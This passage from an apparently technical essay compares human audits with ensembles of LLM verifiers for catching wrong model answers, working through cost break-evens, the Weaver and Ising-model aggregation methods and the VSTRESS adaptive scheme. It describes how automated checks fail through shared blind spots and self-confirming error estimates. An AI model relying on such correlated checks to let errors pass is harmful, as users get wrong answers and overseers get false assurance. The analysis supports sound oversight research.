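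A strong verifier also has to be good at the task it checks. Rajput and colleagues attribute the low false acceptance on MATH to the verifiers' ability to solve most of the problems themselves. When the generator is already close to the best model available, a much stronger verifier isn't available. They add that if the strong verifier also answers the escalated questions, its mistakes are not independent of the errors it misses when verifying, so it may replace a wrong answer with another that it would also accept.

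### Checking a sample against the truth

An audit compares an answer with the truth, which in practice usually requires a person to check it. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, an oracle labelled a random share of the inputs, including some where the verifier had accepted a wrong answer, and the generator learned from those labels. Auditing 40% of inputs lowered the floor from 0.25 to 0.22, while using four verifiers lowered it to 0.14.

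Before retraining, about 34 of every 100 random audits find a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. The rest are wasted, with about 10 finding a wrong answer that the verifier had already rejected and 56 finding a correct answer. The paper's explanation for the waste, that most audits fall on inputs where the verifier isn't blind, can't be literally true here because the blind region covers 70% of inputs and the audits are random. A more accurate generator increases the waste. In the running example, only 4 audits in 100 find an accepted error.

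The generator's own limits also restrict how much auditing can help. A single verifier would accept roughly 76% to 82% of the errors that remain after training on true labels, so auditing everything would lower the floor only to about 0.19 or 0.20. Auditing 40% of inputs at random achieved at least half of the possible reduction. Better targeting would have reached the limit set by full auditing with fewer audits, but could not have lowered it.

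Rajput and colleagues call random audits "far cheaper" than the ensemble. They price the ensemble at m verifier calls per query but give no price for an oracle check, and the comparison depends on that price. The audits use 0.4 checks per query to remove 0.03 of error, or about 13 checks for each error prevented. The three extra verifiers use about 27 calls for each error prevented, so the ensemble costs less once an oracle check costs more than about two verifier calls. Because the published floors are rounded, the break-even could be between 1.6 and 2.4 calls. Counting the ensemble's extra escalations at 25 calls each would raise the break-even to about six calls at most.

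A person who earns $30 an hour and needs one minute to check each answer costs $0.50 per check, about as much as 1,700 calls to the small verifier in the priced example.

However, the comparison includes the cost of both methods for as long as the system runs, and audits for training can stop when training does. If the simulated audits covered 40% of the 600 inputs in each of eight rounds, they used 1,920 labels. Over a million later queries, those labels would prevent 30,000 errors at no further cost. Three extra verifiers would prevent 110,000 but would need 3 million calls. At that volume, audits are cheaper per error if a label costs less than about 430 calls, and human labels at $0.50 would break even at roughly 4 million queries. So audits can be "far cheaper" for a large system whose queries stay much the same. But audits of this kind depend on retraining, which failed on real models.

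#### Choosing which answers to audit

Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the answers on which the verifier's confidence is lowest, though they did not test this. Such audits would help with borderline cases, but the verifier may be quite confident about the errors in its blind spot. In their simulation, it accepts every answer in the blind spot, so its verdicts there give no sign of uncertainty.

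Disagreement with a different verifier is a more promising signal. In the running example with an f of 5%, the first verifier accepts 40 wrong answers and 855 correct ones. A second, independent verifier would reject 24 of those wrong answers and 43 of the correct ones. Auditing these 67 answers finds as many errors as auditing about 540 accepted answers at random. Auditing only disagreements misses the 16 errors that both verifiers accept, so some of the budget still has to go to a random sample.

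Audits can also act as a last check before delivery, with a person reading every accepted answer. After one verifier, 1 accepted answer in 22 is wrong, so at $0.50 a check each error costs about $11 to find. After four verifiers with independent misses, 1 in 287 is wrong and each error costs $144 to find. With 10 shared misses, 1 in 67 is wrong and the cost is $33. Zellinger and Thomson suggest a price of $100 per error for medical note-taking. At that price, a person should read every accepted answer if the verifiers share misses, but not if their misses are independent. In the shared case, a fifth verifier was no use at any price, so the next dollar should go to human review.

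#### Audits as a measurement

An audit can also measure how many errors get through, which an ensemble can't do. When Rajput and colleagues retrained real models, they had the verifier check the delivered answers again, as an operator without an answer key might. Its estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because the errors it had already accepted passed again.

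Adding verifiers makes this estimate of the error rate look better but no more informative. Under the any-dissent rule, every generator answer that reaches a user has already passed all the checks, so repeating them will find almost no errors, whatever J is. A modest random audit would have exposed the problem in these tests. At a true error rate of 14%, a sample of 100 delivered answers contains 14 wrong ones on average, compared with the 3 implied by the verifier's estimate. Even an operator who spends nearly the whole budget on verifiers should therefore keep some money for labels.

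### Learning how much each verdict counts

The any-dissent rule rejects an answer if any verifier rejects it, which ignores some of the information in the verdicts. In the running example, with four independent verifiers and an f of 5%, an answer that three accept and one rejects is still 91% likely to be correct, slightly more likely than an unchecked answer. A rule that took each verifier's reliability into account could weigh the rejection against the three acceptances.

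*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that learns such weights with very few labels. Weaver converts each verifier's scores into accept-or-reject votes, discards verifiers that accept nearly every answer or reject nearly every answer, estimates how accurate the rest are, and combines their votes into a probability that the answer is correct. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver used 33 reward models and LLM judges to pick the answer with the highest probability.

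Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen answer was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a single answer and 72.2% for the most common of the 100 answers. Picking the best of many answers is a different task from deciding whether to deliver one, so these gains can't be converted into a value of J. But an operator could use the same probability to accept or reject single answers, with a threshold based on how serious an error would be.

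#### When copies look like experts

Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. If their errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct, the agreement rate of any pair depends only on the accuracy of the two verifiers and the share of answers that are correct. With three or more verifiers, the pairs are enough to solve for the accuracies without an answer key.

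Shared errors distort this method's accuracy estimates. Suppose half the answers are correct and three verifiers are each right 75% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. If their errors are independent, every pair agrees on 62.5% of answers, and the equations give the right accuracy of 75%. Now suppose two of the verifiers always give the same verdict. They agree on every answer, while each still agrees with the third on 62.5%. The equations then estimate that the two copies are 100% accurate and the third verifier is 62.5% accurate. The method overestimates the copies and underestimates the only verifier that adds information.

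One pair of copies would do less damage among 33 verifiers, but a large group from one model family could have a similar effect. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the scores of their larger verifiers, and treat low correlation as a sign of diversity. But good verifiers have to correlate somewhat, because they all track the truth. In the example above, two independent verifiers that are right 75% of the time have a correlation of 0.25. A value near zero suggests many of the raw scores had little to do with correctness. The researchers also saw the gains shrink as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

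#### Compressing the ensemble

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined output (distillation). According to the abstract, this model keeps 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy (98.2% in the main text) and cuts verification compute by up to 99.97%. Keeping 98.7% lowers accuracy from 87.7% to 86.6%, or about one more error per 100 questions.

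The paper also reports that compute per question fell from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), a 97% reduction, which seems to conflict with the figure of more than 99.9%. The two percentages are consistent if both exaFLOP totals include generating the 100 answers. The paper reports that the small model adds only 0.57% to the compute used for generation, so generation would account for nearly all of the 1.01 exaFLOPs, and the reduction for verification alone would be above 99.9%.

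A verifier this cheap would save an any-dissent ensemble less than those percentages suggest. In the priced example, calls to four small verifiers cost $1.20 of the $10.80 total and most of the rest pays for escalations, so making verification free would cut the bill by only 11%.

Shared errors should survive distillation. The small model learns from the ensemble's verdicts, so a wrong answer that every verifier accepts is labelled correct in its training data. If those wrong answers have something in common, such as a persuasive style, the small model can learn to accept other answers that share it. It may smooth out some of the random mistakes that individual verifiers make, but nothing in its training shows it that a shared belief is false. It may also add errors of its own. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the small model and the ensemble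 fail on the same answers. They also trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmarks, so an operator with other kinds of questions would probably have to train a new model.

#### Models that allow for dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption that judges err independently. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each judge its own tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a coupling that makes a joint yes more or less likely. In the most general version, the couplings can differ between items whose true label is yes and items whose true label is no. With vⱼ equal to 1 if verifier j accepts and 0 if it rejects, the log-odds that an answer is correct are

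b₀ + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ bⱼₖvⱼvₖ

where the second sum runs over all pairs. If two verifiers are more strongly coupled on wrong answers than on correct ones, their b is negative and their joint acceptance counts for less than the two acceptances would separately. If the couplings are the same for correct and wrong answers, the pair terms cancel and an ordinary weighted vote is optimal, though with different weights.

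These models learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabeled items and were compared with majority voting on three tasks. The verdicts came from six LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
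| Is the summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains need no extra verifier calls. The summary results are the least certain, because each of the 20 random splits used 1,000 of the 1,100 items for training and left only about 100 for testing. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test the any-dissent rule, and accuracy does not show how many wrong items passed.

They also prove that a vote that assumes the judges are independent can keep failing on a fixed share of items however many judges take part, even if each judge is better than chance. On those items, the judges agree on the wrong label. The best possible rule still recovers the right label because, in the model used for the proof, the judges agree this strongly, on either label, only when the true label is yes. To do the same in practice, an operator would need wrong answers to leave a similarly recognisable pattern.

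Errors that every verifier accepts leave no such pattern, since they get the same verdicts as an obviously correct answer. The any-dissent rule already rejects any answer that draws an objection, so a better way of combining verdicts can't reduce J without also rejecting the answers that all the verifiers accept. It can accept some correct answers that drew a single objection. It can also estimate the remaining risk more accurately. With 10 shared misses, that risk is the 1 in 67 given above, not the 1 in 287 that independence implies.

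### Calling verifiers one at a time

A fixed ensemble makes the same calls for every query unless a verifier rejects the answer. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing each call based on the results of earlier ones. The system first runs all the verifiers on a calibration set with known answers. It uses the results to estimate how much each remaining verifier would reveal about whether an answer is correct, given the verdicts so far. It subtracts a margin for sampling error from this estimate, divides by the price of the call and picks the verifier with the highest score. It stops when it is confident enough that the answer is right or wrong. It abstains if the budget runs out or no remaining call is worth its price before then.

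The measure is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of uncertainty a verdict removes. In the running example with an f of 5%, the first verifier's verdict removes about 0.13 bits, and a second, independent verifier removes about 0.09 more. Calling the first verifier again removes none if it always repeats its verdict, however accurate it is. The system also tracks how often verifiers accept, disagree or fail to respond, and returns to a fixed stopping rule if these rates drift too far from the calibration data.

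Information is still only a proxy for what the operator wants. The marginal rule described earlier compares the cost of a call with the loss it prevents, and bits don't measure that loss. A verdict that raises the chance of correctness from 96% to 98% carries information, but it is worth nothing if the system would deliver the answer either way.

Estimating these scores also takes many labels. A calibration set of 1,000 answers with a base error rate of 10% contains 100 wrong answers, and only about 6 of those would get past three independent verifiers. The system would have to estimate a fourth verifier's score largely from those 6. The margin for sampling error could easily reduce that score to zero, and the system would stop for lack of data even if the fourth verifier was good.

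The published evidence for the method is weak. Much of it comes from 512 records with artificial labels and artificially corrupted verdicts. A table of measured dependence between verifiers is also inconsistent. The overlap in errors falls from 0.78 for repeated calls to one model to 0.32 for models from different families, as expected, but the correlation between verdicts rises from 0.21 to 0.69, when it should usually fall. The table also lists a 42.7% disagreement rate and a kappa of 0.74 for models from different families. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, so it can't exceed the raw agreement rate, which would be 57.3%. Either the columns describe different data or some of them are wrong.

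In the main comparison, each policy could make about 5,120 calls. One call on each of 5,120 items gave a balanced accuracy of 60.5% (the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong answers). Five calls on each of 1,024 items gave 63.8%, and the adaptive policy, which averaged 3.4 calls per item on 1,497 items, gave 65.4%. If each item counts once, the adaptive policy's 1.6-point lead over five fixed calls is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, so this comparison doesn't establish that Hu and colleagues' policy is better, though it may well be.

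The stopping rule also treats any two queries with the same verdicts alike, even if the generator is much more likely to be wrong on one of them. An operator who knows which kinds of query are risky can improve on the rule without new theory. Suppose the generator is wrong on 2% of one half of the queries and 18% of the other, which keeps the overall error rate at 10%.

| Policy | Verifier calls per 1,000 queries | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
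|---|---|---|---|
| Three verifiers on every query | 3,000 | 6.4 | 128 |
| One on the safer half, four on the riskier half | 2,500 | 6.3 | 101 |

Splitting the queries gives the same protection with a sixth fewer calls and a fifth fewer false rejections. At the prices used earlier, the 27 avoided escalations save about $0.95 per 1,000 queries, compared with $0.15 for the avoided calls. The calculation assumes independent verifiers with a β of 0.40 and an f of 5% in both halves. Using the same β for both halves is a fair assumption in mathematics, where Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors verifiers caught. If f is higher on the riskier half, putting four verifiers there would reject more correct answers than the table shows.
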